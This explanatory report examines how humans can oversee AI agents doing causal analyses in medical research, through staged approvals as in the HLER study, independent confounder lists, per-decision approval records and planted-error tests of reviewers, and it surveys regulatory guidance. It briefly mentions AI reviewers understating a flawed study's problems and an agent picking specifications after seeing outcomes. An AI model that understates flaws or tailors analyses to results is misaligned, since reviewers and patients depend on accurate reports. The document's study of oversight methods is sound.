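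*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the closest test of this approach. In its system, HLER, language models propose questions and designs, while fixed code prepares the data and computes the estimates. A person must approve the research question, then the identification strategy, and finally publication, and sees no estimates until the first two decisions are made. In the comparison system, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) also writes the data and estimation code, and no human approval is required.

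Each system attempted 100 studies using four population datasets. Three experts found critical failures in 72% of the comparison system's studies and 16% of HLER's. But Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success for HLER when the person refused to publish a flawed study, and the comparison system had no way to refuse. The experts still judged the identification strategy not credible in 35% of HLER's studies. Much of HLER's advantage therefore seems to come from stopping bad studies, which is useful for safety, rather than from better analysis by the agent.

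A smaller test separated the effect of human approval from that of the fixed code. The table gives the share of studies that failed, with 20 studies in each cell.

| | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for the data | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 studies failed with human approval and 21 of 40 failed without it. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

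One of HLER's studies asked whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation. The software's diagnostic showed that the insured and comparison groups were already on different trends before the scheme began. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem and treated analyses of smaller samples as possible fixes. The problem became more prominent over repeated reviews, and the person in charge judged it serious enough to refuse publication.

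### Listing confounders before reading the agent's list

Reviewers should write their own list of confounders before they open the agent's. Suppose the agent leaves out an important confounder in 20% of studies, and a doctor working alone would miss it in 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 6% of studies. If the doctor reads the agent's list first and then notices the omission only a fifth of the time, the confounder is missing from the final list in 16% of studies. In the system by Lee and colleagues, the expert approves or rejects a finished list, which makes the second outcome more likely.

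The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is encouraging but mixed. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But the dermatologists in the CORA study also answered first, and they gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium*, AI advice improved clinicians' diagnoses whether it came as a first or a second opinion.

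The doctor's separate list leaves a record of the disagreement even if the doctor later defers to the agent. The team should require a written reason for every variable that appears on only one of the lists. When someone removes a confounder from the doctor's list, a second person should check the reason.

### Recording who approved what

A record with a separate entry for each decision is better than a single signature on the finished report, which doesn't show what the signer checked. Each entry gives the name of the person who approved the decision, the date, the evidence they looked at and whether they had already seen the outcomes. For severity, the entry might say that a doctor didn't rely on the column name but compared 20 patient charts with the dataset, and found that all 20 severity scores came from before the first dose.

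No experiment seems to have compared separate approvals with a single signature. The support for separate approvals is indirect and comes from HLER's separate decisions and from the audits that worked much better with a full record. Recording each approval separately also helps when an error is discovered later, because the team can find every other study that relied on the same decision.

### Redoing some analyses and planting known errors

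A reviewer should redo the analysis for a few randomly chosen studies, starting from the question and the raw data, without seeing the agent's plan or estimate. If 15% of analyses are wrong, a sample of five has a 56% chance of including at least one wrong analysis (1 − 0.85⁵), and a sample of ten has an 80% chance. These checks can reveal a recurring problem, but they won't catch one-off errors in the studies nobody redoes.

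A mismatch between two analyses doesn't show which one is wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and that a third check of the disagreements found errors in both the agent's work and the human audit. Two sound analyses can also differ because they have different estimands, so the team should compare the estimands before looking for a mistake in the code.

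The team can also test its reviewers, as it would test a critic agent, by mixing analyses with planted errors into the normal work. An altered analysis might leave out a confounder, adjust for bacterial load on day three, or report the wrong coefficient. Reviewers should know that some analyses are altered but not which ones, and someone must make sure that the altered versions never reach a decision-maker.

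If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. If they catch four, it is 20%, with an interval of about 8% to 42%. Twenty planted errors are usually enough to distinguish a 60% detection rate from a 20% one. A team that finds three real errors in 100 analyses and catches 20% of planted ones can estimate that about 15 analyses are wrong (3/0.20). This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

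The team should also count how many sound analyses the reviewers reject, as with a critic. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tests AI reviewers of scientific code on both planted defects (65) and harmless changes (69). Depending on the model, the reviewers caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that got past the automatic tests and rejected 0 to 40 of the harmless changes, although most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses. The same design would work for human reviewers of causal analyses.

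### The hours it takes

The Mayo Clinic analysts estimated that a study takes 40 hours without the agent and 28 with it. By these estimates, the agent saves time only if review takes less than 12 hours per study. The review times below are assumptions.

| Task | Hours per study | Extra work because of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the estimand and assumptions | 2 | No |
| Writing an independent list of confounders | 1 | No |
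| Checking the code, data and report | 2 | Yes |
| Redoing one study in 20 by hand, at 40 hours each | 2 | Yes |
| Reviewing one planted error for every five studies, at 3 hours each | 0.6 | Yes |

A careful team would do the first two tasks anyway. The other tasks add 4.6 hours, which leaves a saving of 7.4 hours per study. If the team redid one study in five, the repeats alone would average eight hours per study, and the saving would shrink to 1.4 hours. The saving also depends on whether the 28 hours already include some checking. The best evidence that human approval works comes from HLER, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on its approvals.

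Checking a short analysis can take longer than running it. The agents that Miao and colleagues ran took about 15 minutes each, while a careful check of one reported result might take two hours. Running more of these analyses saves little time if a person has to check each one.

### What regulators and institutions require

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence for regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products. The FDA asks a company to define the question and the model's role in answering it, then assess the risk based on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company then plans tests of the model's credibility, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for its role.

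Under this approach, an agent whose estimate is the main evidence that a drug works would need far more scrutiny than one that suggests covariates to a statistician. The FDA's draft guidance doesn't cover AI that only improves efficiency, for instance by helping to write a submission, without affecting patient safety or the reliability of the results. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, and companies should check for a final version before relying on the draft's wording.

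The FDA's 2023 guidance on real-world evidence applies whether or not a company uses AI. In it, the FDA asks companies to describe in the protocol which data sources they looked at and what they found in exploratory analyses, and recommends audit trails of who analysed the data. An agent's complete log could provide much of this information.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a reflection paper on AI in 2024 that makes drug companies responsible for the models and data they use. If AI transforms or analyses clinical trial data, the EMA treats it as part of the statistical analysis. For late-stage trials, companies must describe the data preparation and the models in advance in the statistical analysis plan. An agent that chose its own specifications after seeing the outcomes would not fit these rules. In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for AI in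 drug development. One is to test the whole system, including how people interact with the AI. A test with planted errors would be one way to do that.

Two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, apply to a study whether or not an agent does the work. E9(R1), from 2019, sets out how to define the estimand of a clinical trial. M14, adopted in 2025, covers drug-safety studies that use real-world data. Under M14, researchers should write a protocol that justifies the design, the data and the handling of confounding before they begin the analysis.

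The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds authors responsible for everything they submit, including material that AI produced. It also requires them to disclose their use of AI and doesn't allow an AI system to be an author. Companies that use agents for internal decisions face no such rule unless they write their own. Netflix's oci-agent has a person write the analysis plan, but this doesn't require anyone to certify the result. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch, so a company could comply by having someone skim the report and sign it.
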